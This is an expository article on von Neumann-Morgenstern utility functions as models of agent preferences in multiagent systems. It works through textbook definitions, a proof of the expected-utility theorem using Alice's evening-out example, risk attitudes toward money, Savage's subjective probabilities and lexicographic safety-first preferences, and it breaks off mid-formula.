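# Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions as a model of agent preferences in multiagent systems

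## What a utility function is and why multiagent systems use one

A von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function assigns a real number to each outcome an agent might face, so that the agent prefers one risky option to another exactly when the first has a higher probability-weighted average of these numbers, called its expected utility. It is named after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who developed the theory in the 1940s. Researchers on multiagent systems (systems in which several robots, programs or people each act on their own information) usually start by assuming that every agent has such a function. They also assume that the function captures everything the agent cares about and that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Vidal (2007), in *Fundamentals of Multiagent Systems*, calls this "a common simplifying assumption", but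 it combines several claims that can fail separately.

### The basic terms

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. For example, a cyclist who looks out of the window before work and decides whether to pack a raincoat is an agent.

A world state is a complete description of how things are, including what nobody can detect. For a cyclist, it might include the dry street in front of the house, the rain cloud behind the hill and the slow puncture in her back tyre. Her percept is what she senses at one moment, here the sight of a dry street. Many world states would give her that same percept, some with a cloud behind the hill and some without. Together they make up one perceivable state, a class of world states that she can tell apart from those in other classes, such as those with a wet street, but not from each other.

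An outcome is anything an agent ranks by preference. This morning she has three, from best to worst: arriving dry with an empty bag, arriving dry after carrying the coat, and arriving soaked. In other models, agents rank other things, such as the combined actions of several agents or a whole history of what an agent did and saw. Her preference relation specifies, for any two outcomes, which one she ranks at least as high as the other.

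Leaving the coat at home gives her a lottery, which is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. She might have a 70% chance of arriving dry with an empty bag and a 30% chance of arriving soaked. Suppose her utility is 10 for arriving dry with an empty bag, 8 for packing the coat, and 0 for arriving soaked. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so leaving the coat has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Packing it has a utility of 8 in any weather, so she packs it.

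### Two textbook definitions

Vidal first describes a utility function as a map from states of the world, or outcomes of a game, to real numbers. Then he narrows it. Agent i's function has the form

$$u_i : S \to \mathbb{R}$$

where S is the set of states that the agent can perceive. Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown's textbook *Multiagent Systems* (2009) has no such restriction. There a utility function is a mapping from states of the world to real numbers, and nothing requires the agent to be able to tell those states apart.

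The difference matters when an agent cares about an outcome it will never learn. Suppose the cyclist gives her spare inner tube to a stranded stranger and hopes that he gets home, but will never hear whether he did. Under Shoham and Leyton-Brown's definition, her utility function can assign a higher number to the world where he gets home than to the world where he does not. Under Vidal's definition, both worlds fall into the same perceivable state and receive the same number, so the function cannot represent her hope. Similarly, a robot whose only sensor registers bright or dark has a function with two entries under Vidal's definition, however complicated its surroundings.

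Uncertainty also comes in at different places. Shoham and Leyton-Brown average over the states the agent might be in. Vidal averages over the states its action might lead to. He writes T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, and defines the expected utility of the action as

$$E[u_i, s, a] = \sum_{s' \in S} T(s, a, s')\, u_i(s')$$

An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of all the states it could produce, each multiplied by its probability. The cyclist's sum has this form, with two possible results for leaving the coat. Vidal assumes that the agent knows the probabilities, which is a further idealisation beyond the utility function itself.

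The two books also relate numbers and preferences in opposite directions. Vidal starts with numbers and derives a preference ordering from them. That ordering must be consistent because, for real numbers, a ≥ b and b ≥ c imply a ≥ c. Shoham and Leyton-Brown start with preferences and ask when suitable numbers exist. This is harder because an agent with circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, has no utility function. Anyone who starts with numbers will not notice this problem, since numbers cannot produce circular preferences.

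### Order, distance and the four axioms

In an ordinal utility function, only the order of the numbers has meaning. If the cyclist's 10, 8 and 0 were ordinal, 10, 6 and 0 would represent her preferences just as well, because the ranking is the same. But replacing 8 with 6 puts the coat below the gamble, which has an expected value of 7. Comparing expected values therefore requires a cardinal utility function, in which the relative sizes of the differences also have meaning.

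The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. If the person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff represent these preferences. So do 1, 4 and 5, which are the first set multiplied by 4, plus 1. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant is called a positive affine transformation, and it doesn't change the preferences that the utilities represent. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit is a transformation of the same kind.

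Since the zero and the unit are arbitrary, two people's utilities are not on a common scale. One traveller may love Cardiff and another may only dislike it less than the alternatives, yet the same three numbers can represent both travellers' preferences.

A cardinal function of this kind exists only if the agent's preferences meet certain conditions, usually stated as four axioms. Completeness requires the agent to rank any two lotteries, even if only as equals. Transitivity requires an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, to rank A at least as high as C. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same chance of the same third option not change which of them the agent prefers. If the cyclist prefers the coat, for example, she should still prefer it when she hears there is a one in ten chance that the office is shut and she will not ride at all.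 Continuity requires that, given a best, a middle and a worst option, some mixture of the best and the worst be exactly as good as the middle one. This means no outcome can be so bad that the agent would refuse any chance of it, however small, whatever the gain.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent who satisfies these conditions ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Their proof uses a lottery like the one over holidays to determine each outcome's utility. Conversely, an agent who maximises the expected value of a utility function satisfies all four conditions.

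### Where the theory came from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted such numbers at a time when economics was moving away from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists once treated utility as a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could measure it accurately, and he used only comparisons of better and worse. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen argued that economics should drop cardinal utility altogether.

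A theory of games needs more than a ranking of outcomes. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player with a fixed habit loses to any opponent who spots it, so it is sensible to choose at random. A random strategy produces a lottery over wins and losses. Comparing such strategies requires averaging their payoffs, so Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed numbers that could legitimately be averaged.

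Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) discussed the matter mainly in qualitative terms and promised a proof in a journal. They later found it more convenient to print the axiomatic proof as an appendix to the second edition, which has a preface dated September 1946 and which Princeton University Press published in 1947. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had devised similar tools in 1926. The new utility had little to do with the old one. Theorists started with preferences and constructed numbers to fit them, so the cyclist's 8 for carrying a coat does not measure how pleasant the ride feels.

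### Why designers adopted the model

Vidal describes the aim of multiagent research as turning a description of what a whole system should do into behaviour for individual agents. Giving each agent a utility function helps because it puts everything that bears on the agent's choices, such as payments, costs and risks, on one scale. Vidal's example is a delivery robot that is paid for each package, uses electricity, and gives up other deliveries it could have made in the meantime. Suppose the payment is worth 10 units of utility, the electricity costs 2, and the best alternative delivery would have brought in 5. The robot should take the job, because it comes out 3 units ahead. If the route also carries a one in twenty chance of a fall that would lose it 100 units, the expected loss of 5 exceeds that gain, and the robot should decline.

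Utility is different from money. Vidal compares Bill, who has 100 million dollars, with Tim, who has nothing. Another million dollars would change Tim's life but hardly affect Bill's. Vidal reports that, very roughly, people's utility for money grows in proportion to the amount when the sums are small and only logarithmically when they are large.

An agent can also use these utilities to decide what information is worth getting. In Vidal's example, a doctor has provisionally chosen a drug and is deciding whether to order a test. The value of the test result is the expected utility of prescribing with it minus the expected utility of prescribing without it, which is zero if she would prescribe the same drug whatever the result. A robot can use this calculation to decide which sensor to switch on or which message to send.

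Utility functions also connect multiagent systems to game theory, which already described how agents with such functions interact. *Multiagent Framework*, the opening section of a textbook chapter on the subject, gives each agent its own utility, which depends on an outcome that all the agents influence. At one extreme, the agents share a single function and cooperate fully, while at the other, one can win only if another loses. Most interactions fall between these extremes. For example, two neighboring shops both want a clean and inviting street, but they compete for the same customers.

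Vidal says the model's popularity is probably due to its flexibility and its roots in game theory and artificial intelligence. He adds that it is not always the best way to describe a problem. Some researchers instead model agents as systems that draw logical inferences, and others take ideas from ant colonies or the immune system.

### What "selfish" means

Game theorists call an agent selfish, or self-interested, if it maximises its own utility function, whatever that function contains. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that the states an agent likes can include good things happening to other agents. A parent who gives up a holiday to pay for a child's schooling is selfish in this sense if the parent prefers the schooling to the holiday. Designers use this to make agents cooperate. Vidal describes systems in which each agent receives higher utility for helping the others, so agents that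 maximise their own utility look cooperative to an onlooker.

A utility function can include concern for others, so the common complaint that people and machines are not always selfish is not an objection to the model. But if the function can include anything, saying that "the agent maximises its utility" rules out very little until someone specifies the outcomes.

### Describing, prescribing and specifying

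People use the model in three ways. An economist who fits a utility function to a shopper's purchases is describing her behaviour as if she were maximising that function. A philosopher who says that a rational person would maximise expected utility is prescribing how people should choose. An engineer who writes down a function and builds a robot to pursue it is specifying the robot's goal.

Observed choices can count against a utility function as a description of an agent's preferences. Vidal reports an experiment in which people choose between two offers. In the first, they get 10,000 dollars and an even chance of another 10,000. In the second, they get 20,000 dollars but return 10,000 if a coin lands heads. Both offers give an even chance of ending with 10,000 or 20,000 dollars, yet a large majority prefers the first. No utility function over final sums can represent that preference, because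 every such function gives the two offers the same expected utility.

Researchers who fit the model to people usually allow for some error. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the commonest version in machine learning, Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of a choice c proportional to an exponential of its expected utility:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

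When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, her probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. The cyclist's two options are worth 8 and 7, so with β at 1 she packs her coat on about 73% of such mornings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this kind of noise cannot explain systematic departures from the best choice, and the two cash offers support their objection. The offers have equal expected utility, so people should split evenly between them, but they do not.

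None of this is a problem for someone who uses the model to prescribe how agents should choose, because they can reply that the majority has made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly treats expected utility theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate. An argument that a sensible agent may break one of the axioms would count against this prescriptive use, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think there are good arguments of this sort. They also stress that the theory demands little, since an agent can be perfectly coherent while pursuing dreadful ends.

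A specification can also go wrong because the function may not express what the engineer wanted, or because the finished machine may not pursue it. In practice, specifying what a machine should pursue often depends on describing what people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, people compare pairs of answers. Engineers fit a reward function to these comparisons, assuming that people's choices roughly maximise something. They then train the model to score well on that function, so any mistake in describing people's preferences becomes part of the model's specification.

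Some critics doubt that the descriptive use is ever free of value judgements. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that adopting the framework of utility maximisation already brings in value-laden assumptions, and urges researchers who work on aligning AI with human values to take the framework's weaknesses seriously. The two cash offers lend this criticism some support. A utility function could represent the majority's choice if its outcomes included having to hand money back. A modeller who counts only the final sums is therefore treating it as an error to mind the loss.

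## Alice's evening out and how lotteries produce utility numbers

In *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) introduce utility functions with the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to go to a club, see a film or watch a video at home. Alone, she would get a utility of 100 from the club, 50 from the film and 50 from the video. If she goes out, though, she may run into two other people, Bob and Carol. Bob, her nemesis, lowers her utility by only 40 at the cinema, where she can try to ignore him, but by 90 at the club, where he pesters her endlessly. Carol is a friend whose company multiplies the remaining utility by 1.5.

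Bob spends 60% of his evenings at the club and 40% at the cinema. Carol spends 25% of hers at the club and 75% at the cinema. If their movements are independent, the chance that both are at the club is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.

| Bob is at | Carol is at | Chance | Alice at the club | Alice at the cinema | Alice at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| club | club | 0.15 | 15 | 50 | 50 |
| cinema | club | 0.10 | 150 | 10 | 50 |
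| club | cinema | 0.45 | 10 | 75 | 50 |
| cinema | cinema | 0.30 | 100 | 15 | 50 |
| Expected utility | | | 51.75 | 46.75 | 50 |

For the club, the sum is 0.15 × 15 + 0.10 × 150 + 0.45 × 10 + 0.30 × 100 = 51.75. Alice therefore goes to the club, even though Bob is usually there and Carol usually is not. She would rather stay home than go to the cinema, even though she would probably meet Carol and avoid Bob there.

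The club's expected utility is only 1.75 higher than the next best option's, so the result depends on the exact numbers, which the story gives without justification. Shoham and Leyton-Brown acknowledge that two assumptions need defending. The first is that a single number can capture how much Alice likes an evening, however many things she cares about. The second is that she should consider only the average of these numbers and ignore, for example, their spread. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem justifies both by deriving the numbers from Alice's preferences between lotteries.

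### Measuring an outcome with a lottery

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, Von Neumann and Morgenstern give the example of someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. We can find out which of the two preferences is stronger by offering him a choice between a cup of coffee and a glass that holds either tea or milk, with a 50% chance of each. If he takes the coffee, its utility for him is closer to tea's than to milk's.

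Varying the probabilities in a lottery gives an outcome's exact position on the utility scale, as it did for the holiday in Bangkok. Alice's best possible evening is at the club with Carol and without Bob, which has a utility of 150 in the table. Her worst is an evening with Bob and without Carol, which has a utility of 10 in either place. Suppose she can stay at home or accept a lottery that gives her the best evening with probability p and the worst one otherwise. The value of p at which she is indifferent between the two is her utility for staying at home, on a scale where the worst evening has utility 0 and the best has utility 1.

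If Alice's preferences fit the table, the value for home is (50 − 10)/(150 − 10) = 2/7, or about 29%. The same method gives 9/14 for the club with nobody she knows, 13/28 for the film with Carol alone, and 1/28 for either place with both Bob and Carol.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern infer the relative sizes of the drinker's preferences from his answers about which of two things he would rather have. An experimenter can collect these answers by asking, and nobody has to judge the size of a preference. This is their reply to the possible objection that the method is circular because it treats one preference as larger than another.

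### The proof, step by step

Shoham and Leyton-Brown's version of the theorem uses six axioms. Completeness, transitivity and continuity are the same as in the list of four in the previous section. The other three replace independence:

- Monotonicity: if Alice prefers one outcome to another, she prefers a lottery between them that gives the better one a higher probability.
- Substitutability: if she is indifferent between two outcomes, she is also indifferent between two lotteries that differ only in which of those outcomes they contain.
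- Decomposability: she is indifferent between any two lotteries that give every final outcome the same probability, even if one of them runs in several stages.

The theorem says that an agent who satisfies all six has a utility function u with two properties. It gives a higher or equal number to whichever of two outcomes the agent likes at least as much, and the utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities:

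$$u([p_1 : o_1, \ldots, p_k : o_k]) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\, u(o_i)$$

The proof starts by choosing a best and a worst outcome. These exist because completeness and transitivity put any finite set of outcomes in order, with ties allowed. If Alice is indifferent between all the outcomes, each one gets the number 0 and the proof is over.

Otherwise, the next step is to show that Alice switches from preferring each middling outcome to preferring the lottery at one particular probability. Suppose the outcome is staying at home. At p = 0 the lottery is certain to give the worst evening, and by decomposability she treats it as that evening, so she prefers home. At p = 1 she prefers the lottery. By monotonicity, raising p always improves the lottery, so once she prefers it to home, she prefers it at every higher p. By completeness, she has an answer at every p, so a questioner can locate the switch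 by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. She takes the lottery at 1/2, stays at home at 1/4, takes the lottery at 3/8 and 5/16, and stays at home at 9/32. Continuing this way, the probabilities converge on 2/7.

Continuity settles what Alice prefers at exactly 2/7, which these axioms leave open. It requires some probability at which she is indifferent, and the changeover is the only candidate. She cannot be indifferent at two different values of p, because transitivity would then make her indifferent between the two lotteries, which monotonicity forbids. The proof can therefore define u(home) as 2/7.

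The numbers must also rank outcomes in Alice's order of preference. The film with Carol alone has utility 13/28, so it is as good to Alice as a 13/28 chance of the best evening. Staying home has utility 2/7, so it is as good to her as a 2/7 chance of the best evening. Since 13/28 is greater than 2/7, she prefers the first lottery by monotonicity, and so by transitivity she prefers the film with Carol to staying home. If two outcomes have the same utility, Alice is indifferent between each of them and the same lottery, so by transitivity she is indifferent between the two outcomes.

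The last step explains the averaging. Going to the club is a lottery over four evenings. Substitutability lets the proof replace each of these evenings with the best-or-worst lottery that Alice finds equally good. Going to the club then has two stages, in which chance first picks one of the four evenings and then runs that evening's lottery. However it goes, she ends up with either the best evening or the worst. Decomposability lets the proof collapse the two stages into one, in which the probability of the best evening is

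$$0.15 \times \tfrac{1}{28} + 0.10 \times 1 + 0.45 \times 0 + 0.30 \times \tfrac{9}{14} \approx 0.298$$

By the definition of u, this probability is the utility of going to the club. It is also the average of the four evenings' utilities. The same calculation gives about 0.263 for the film, and staying home has utility 0.286, so the options rank as they do in the table.

Alice's utilities are themselves probabilities of getting the best outcome, and combining probabilities over two stages means multiplying and adding them, so the proof never assumes that Alice averages anything. If she dislikes risky evenings, that dislike has already affected the probabilities at which she accepted the lotteries, and subtracting more for spread would count it twice.

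Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked whether they had shown too much, and conceded that they had practically defined utility as whatever it is legitimate to average. They also asked what happens to someone who enjoys or hates taking chances. Their axioms leave no room for a separate utility of gambling, and the one that comes closest to excluding it is their version of decomposability, which Shoham and Leyton-Brown call the "no fun in gambling" axiom. If Alice enjoys the suspense of not knowing who will be at the club, for example, she may prefer a two-stage lottery with a long wait in the middle to a single draw with the same odds. The textbook section *Preferences and Utility*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, deals with such cases by making the enjoyment part of the outcome, so an evening at the club after an hour of suspense counts as a different outcome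 from the same evening without it. This preserves the axiom but makes the list of outcomes longer.

### How these axioms relate to independence

Most statements of the theorem replace these three axioms from Shoham and Leyton-Brown with independence, the rule that mixing the same third option into two others does not change the preference between them. Both versions permit the same preferences.

Substitutability is the part of independence that concerns indifference. If Alice likes lotteries A and B equally, mixing each with the same third lottery C leaves her indifferent. *Utility and Foundations*, a set of lecture slides by Leyton-Brown and Wright, gives the example of someone who likes apples and bananas equally and so should be indifferent between a 30% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a banana. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* has a stronger version,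 in which replacing an outcome with one that is at least as good never makes a lottery worse.

Monotonicity follows from independence. For example, independence implies that a 60% chance of the best evening is better than a 30% chance, if the alternative in both cases is the worst evening. The 30% lottery is the same as tossing a fair coin and getting the 60% lottery on heads and the worst evening on tails. The 60% lottery is the same as getting the 60% lottery on both heads and tails, so the two differ only on tails. Independence first implies that the 60% lottery is better than the worst evening, and then that the 60% lottery is better than the 30% lottery. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) derives monotonicity from independence as part of a proof written in Lean 4, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

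Decomposability is usually built into the definition of a lottery. Li defines a lottery as a list of probabilities, one for each final outcome. A two-stage lottery and a one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities are therefore the same lottery, so an agent cannot prefer one to the other. Shoham and Leyton-Brown allow lotteries to have other lotteries as prizes, so they need an axiom that makes agents indifferent between lotteries with the same final probabilities, regardless of the number of stages.

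Conversely, the six axioms imply independence because they imply expected utility. Mixing A and B with the same C multiplies both expected utilities by the same positive number and adds the same amount to each, so their order doesn't change. Li checks this result by computer too.

Substitutability is easy to overlook. Shoham and Leyton-Brown omit it from the sentence introducing the theorem, which lists only the other five axioms. The theorem includes it, and the last step of the proof fails without it.

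Von Neumann and Morgenstern had no explicit independence axiom. According to Fishburn and Wakker's *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995), this caused great confusion until Edmond Malinvaud explained it in 1952. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms describe how to combine utilities, and everything a person likes equally has the same utility. Their notation therefore already assumes that swapping one outcome for an equally liked one changes nothing. The independence condition first appeared in print in 1950, in papers by Jacob Marschak and John Nash.

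### How much freedom is left in the numbers

The proof gives Alice utilities between 0 and 1, while those in the table run from 10 to 150. Multiplying the proof's utilities by 140 and adding 10 gives the table's values, so 2/7 for home becomes 50 again. This is a positive affine transformation, so both sets of numbers describe the same preferences.

No other change will do, and the reason is short. Suppose someone chooses new numbers for the best and worst evenings, with the best still higher. Alice is indifferent between home and a 2/7 chance of the best evening, so if the new numbers are to predict her choices by averaging, home must lie 2/7 of the way up from the worst to the best. The same goes for every other outcome. In symbols, if v is the new function, then

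$$v(o) = v(\text{worst}) + u(o)\,\big[v(\text{best}) - v(\text{worst})\big]$$

Once we choose the zero and the unit of the utility scale, all the other utilities are therefore determined. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compare this with the history of temperature. At first people could say only that one body was warmer than another. Gas thermometers then fixed the relative sizes of temperature differences, but people still had to choose the zero and the size of a degree, as they do now with utility. Thermodynamics later fixed the zero of temperature as well.

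Some calculations with the table's numbers therefore depend on the choice of scale as well as on Alice's preferences. The story's claim that Carol multiplies utility by 1.5 is true only with this choice of zero. Subtracting 10 from every utility changes none of Alice's preferences, but Carol's company then raises the club from 90 to 140 and the film from 40 to 65, which are factors of about 1.56 and 1.63. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. When Bob is elsewhere, Carol's company adds twice as much utility at the club as at the cinema, since 150 − 100 is twice 75 − 50.

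### Taking the square root

Replacing every utility in the table with its square root turns 150 into 12.25, 50 into 7.07 and 10 into 3.16. Larger numbers have larger square roots, so the twelve combinations of where the three people are keep the same order, including any ties. But the expected utilities are now 7.07 for home, 6.44 for the film and 6.23 for the club, so the club drops from first place to last.

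| | Club | Home | Film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the original numbers | 51.75 | 50 | 46.75 |
| Average of the square roots | 6.23 | 7.07 | 6.44 |
| Square root of the average | 7.19 | 7.07 | 6.84 |

The square roots describe a different Alice, who ranks the individual evenings in the same order but chooses differently when offered lotteries. The first Alice prefers a lottery between the best and worst evenings to an evening at home once the chance of the best exceeds 29%, while the second needs a chance of about 43%. Because the square root shrinks large numbers by more than small ones, an unlikely but very good evening counts for less with the second Alice, and she stays at home.

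This exposes a gap in Vidal's account. After defining the utility function, he says that the ordering it produces is reflexive (every state is at least as good as itself), transitive, and comparable (of any two states, at least one is as good as the other). A page later he gives the formula for expected utility. Both Alices' preferences between evenings have all three properties, yet under the formula one Alice goes to the club and the other stays home. So these properties cannot justify the formula or determine which numbers a designer should put into it. The axioms on lotteries do both, but Vidal does not state any.

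A designer specifying a robot's goal does not need to justify the formula, because the robot will maximise whatever average its program computes. But the designer then has to choose the spacing of the numbers as carefully as their order. Someone who ranks the robot's possible results and fills in convenient numbers has also decided which risks the robot will take, perhaps without noticing. This problem arises only when there are at least three levels of preference. With two, any numbers in the right order are a positive affine transformation of any others, so all of them produce the same choices.

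The last row of the table qualifies the distinction between ordinal and cardinal utility. Taking the square root of the finished averages leaves the club ahead, because only the order of the three averages matters at that point. *The Early Debates*, on the History of Economic Thought Website, quotes the economist William Baumol's phrase for this, "cardinal utility which is ordinal". Only the numbers for single outcomes need the right spacing, because they are the ones being averaged.

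### Utility and money

If utilities are hard to measure, a designer might prefer to use money, which already comes in numbers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern do this for most of their book, assuming that everyone pursues money and that money is identical with utility. They call their attitude to the question "mainly opportunistic".

Shoham and Leyton-Brown show what this leaves out with a gamble that has an even chance of paying two million or nothing. If the amounts are utilities, the agent must prefer the gamble to a certain 999,999, because the gamble averages one million. If they are dollars, most people would take the certain sum. That choice is not irrational, because two million dollars is worth less than twice as much to them as one million.

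The shape of a graph of utility against money shows such attitudes. If the curve flattens as it rises, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A lottery between two sums then has a lower average utility than receiving its average payout for certain, so the agent prefers the certain payout. Economists call such an agent risk-averse. A straight line describes an agent who cares only about average winnings, and a curve that steepens describes one who seeks risk.

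*Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a risk-averse agent whose utility runs from 0 for no money to 1 for a million dollars. The agent prefers a certain 300,000 dollars to an even chance of a million or nothing, but prefers that gamble to a certain 275,000. It would give up a certain half a million only for a gamble with more than a 73% chance of the million, so the lottery method assigns half a million dollars a utility of 0.73.

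The same curve shows why insurance can benefit both sides. The agent's utility for 999,000 dollars is about 0.9997, so an agent who owns a million dollars and has a 0.03% chance of losing it all would pay up to 1,000 dollars to remove the risk. The average loss is only 300 dollars. If an insurer charges 600, the agent is better off, and an insurer with many such customers makes about 300 dollars on each.

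Vidal suggests that readers find their own curve by asking whether they would rather have x dollars or an even chance of 2x, and raising x until they start to prefer the certain sum. At that point, their curve has dropped below the straight line. His rough description of utility as linear for small sums and logarithmic for large ones fits a single logarithmic curve. For someone who has 10,000 dollars and whose utility is the logarithm of her total wealth, an even chance of winning 10 dollars is worth about a tenth of a cent less than 5 dollars, so for small bets she behaves almost as if only the average mattered. An even chance of winning 10,000 dollars is worth only about 4,142 dollars to her.

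The axioms do not require utility to have any particular shape as a function of money. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes Chris, who badly wants a toy that costs 30 dollars, would also like one that costs 20, and has little other use for money. With 29 dollars, Chris would gladly take a fair coin flip that wins 1 dollar or loses 9. The bet loses 4 dollars on average, but winning leaves Chris with enough for the better toy, and losing still leaves enough for the other. Chris's preferences satisfy all six axioms, yet a program that maximised Chris's average bank balance would turn down the bet.

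### Where the probabilities come from

So far Alice has known that Bob spends 60% of his evenings at the club, just as Vidal's agents know their probabilities. The theorem also starts with lotteries whose probabilities are given. A small change in these probabilities can change the decision. If Alice puts Bob's chance of being at the club at 62% instead of 60%, the club's expected utility falls to about 49.7 and she should stay at home.

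Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated probabilities as long-run frequencies, so a 60% chance that Bob is at the club means that he spends 60% of his evenings there over a long period. They rejected the view of probability as a personal estimate because they wanted firm numbers for constructing utility. But frequencies do not help much if Bob has just moved to town. In a footnote, they mention that a theory could instead derive probability and preference together. Ramsey had already done so in work from 1926, as the historians' website MacTutor notes, and the statistician Leonard Savage produced the best-known version in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

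Savage starts with states of the world, consequences and acts, but no probabilities. A state specifies everything Alice is unsure about, such as where Bob and Carol are. A consequence is what she ends up with. An act assigns a consequence to every state, and she ranks the acts by preference.

Alice's probabilities can be inferred from her choices between bets. Suppose she can have a bottle of wine if Bob is at the club tonight, or the same bottle if he is at the cinema. If she chooses the first bet, she thinks Bob is more likely to be at the club. This inference assumes that she likes the wine equally well wherever Bob is, and that she would make the same choice if the prize were a book. Savage has an axiom for each assumption. A third axiom, the sure-thing principle, corresponds to the independence axiom. Under this principle, states in which two acts have the same consequence don't affect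 which act she prefers.

Comparing bets on Bob with bets on coin tosses gives an exact number. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 different sequences. If Alice does not mind which of these sequences wins her the bottle, she considers them equally likely. If she would also rather bet on Bob being at the club than on a list of 614 sequences, but would rather bet on a list of 615 than on Bob, then her probability for the club lies between 0.5996 and 0.6006. More tosses narrow the range. Savage's continuity axiom ensures that the states can always be divided finely enough for this. The method is not circular, because comparing bets on the same prize requires no utilities. Once Alice has probabilities, lotteries can measure her utilities as before.

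Savage proved that an agent who satisfies his axioms prefers act f to act g, or is indifferent, exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_P[u(f(s))] \ge \mathbb{E}_P[u(g(s))]$$

where f(s) is the consequence of act f in state s, and the average uses the agent's own probabilities P. These probabilities are unique, and the utility function u is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, stress how far this reaches. An agent who accepts the axioms must treat the chance that Donald Trump wins re-election in the same way as the chance of heads from a fair coin.

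Savage's approach requires Alice to have a much larger set of preferences. His acts can combine any consequences with any states, so she must have preferences even about impossible acts, such as one that gives her an evening at the club without Bob when Bob is at the club. His axioms constrain her beliefs only by requiring them to be consistent with one another, so she can satisfy all of them and still be badly wrong about Bob. Her 60% probability is also stable only if Bob does not choose his evenings according to where he expects to find her.

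## A robot that puts safety first and other agents that break an axiom

An agent that breaks any one of the four axioms has no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, but breaking one is not always a mistake. An engineer may deliberately build a robot that violates continuity, and an agent that works for two people who disagree can easily violate completeness.

### Safety before punctuality

Suppose a delivery robot's trip can end in three ways, from best to worst: safe and on time, safe but late, or in a collision. The robot compares routes by their risk of collision first, and considers punctuality only if two routes carry exactly the same risk. Economists call such a ranking lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

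Continuity requires a probability p at which the robot is indifferent between arriving safely but late for certain and a lottery that gives a safe, punctual delivery with probability p and a collision otherwise. If p is below 1, the lottery carries some risk of collision, so the robot prefers to be late. If p is 1, the lottery guarantees a safe, punctual delivery, so the robot prefers the lottery. The robot is not indifferent at any value of p, so its preferences violate continuity.

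Any utility function that ranks the three outcomes correctly implies such a value. The lottery and the late arrival have the same expected utility at

$$p = \frac{u(\text{late}) - u(\text{collision})}{u(\text{on time}) - u(\text{collision})}$$

which is always less than 1. The function therefore predicts indifference at a point where the robot clearly prefers to be late.

No assignment of single numbers to lotteries reproduces this ranking, even if the numbers don't have to be averages. For any collision risk r below 1, the robot prefers "risk r, otherwise on time" to "risk r, otherwise late", so there would be an interval between the numbers assigned to these two lotteries. The intervals for different risks could not overlap, because the robot ranks every option with a lower risk above every option with a higher one. Each interval contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be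 at least as many fractions as possible risks. This is impossible, because the fractions can be listed one after another and the real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot.

Two numbers for each outcome can represent the robot's preferences. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) starts from a theorem that Melvin Hausner proved in 1954. If an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity, a list of numbers can represent the value of each outcome. The agent compares lotteries by the average of the first number in the list and uses the averages of later numbers only to break ties.

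Hausner's theorem leaves the length of the list open. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom they call Safety First, which says that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, two numbers are enough:

$$u(\text{collision}) = (-1,\, 0), \qquad u(o) = (0,\, v(o)) \ \text{ for every safe outcome } o$$

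Here v is an ordinary utility function for safe outcomes. Suppose v is 1 for arriving on time and 0.9 for arriving late. A fast route that is on time unless the robot collides, with a collision risk of 1 in 1,000, has the value (−0.001, 0.999). A slow route that is late unless the robot collides, with a collision risk of 1 in 2,000, has a value of about (−0.0005, 0.8996). The robot takes the slow route because −0.0005 is greater than −0.001, and it doesn't compare the second numbers.

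Real robots make many decisions in a row. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, acts, and moves to a new state with some probability. Shakerinava and colleagues assume that past events do not change the agent's preferences about the future, unless an event ends the matter altogether. They can then calculate the value of a trip one event at a time. If the rest of the trip is worth (u₁, u₂), putting an event with reward r in front of it gives

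$$\big(u_1,\ (1 + u_1)\, r + \gamma\, u_2\big)$$

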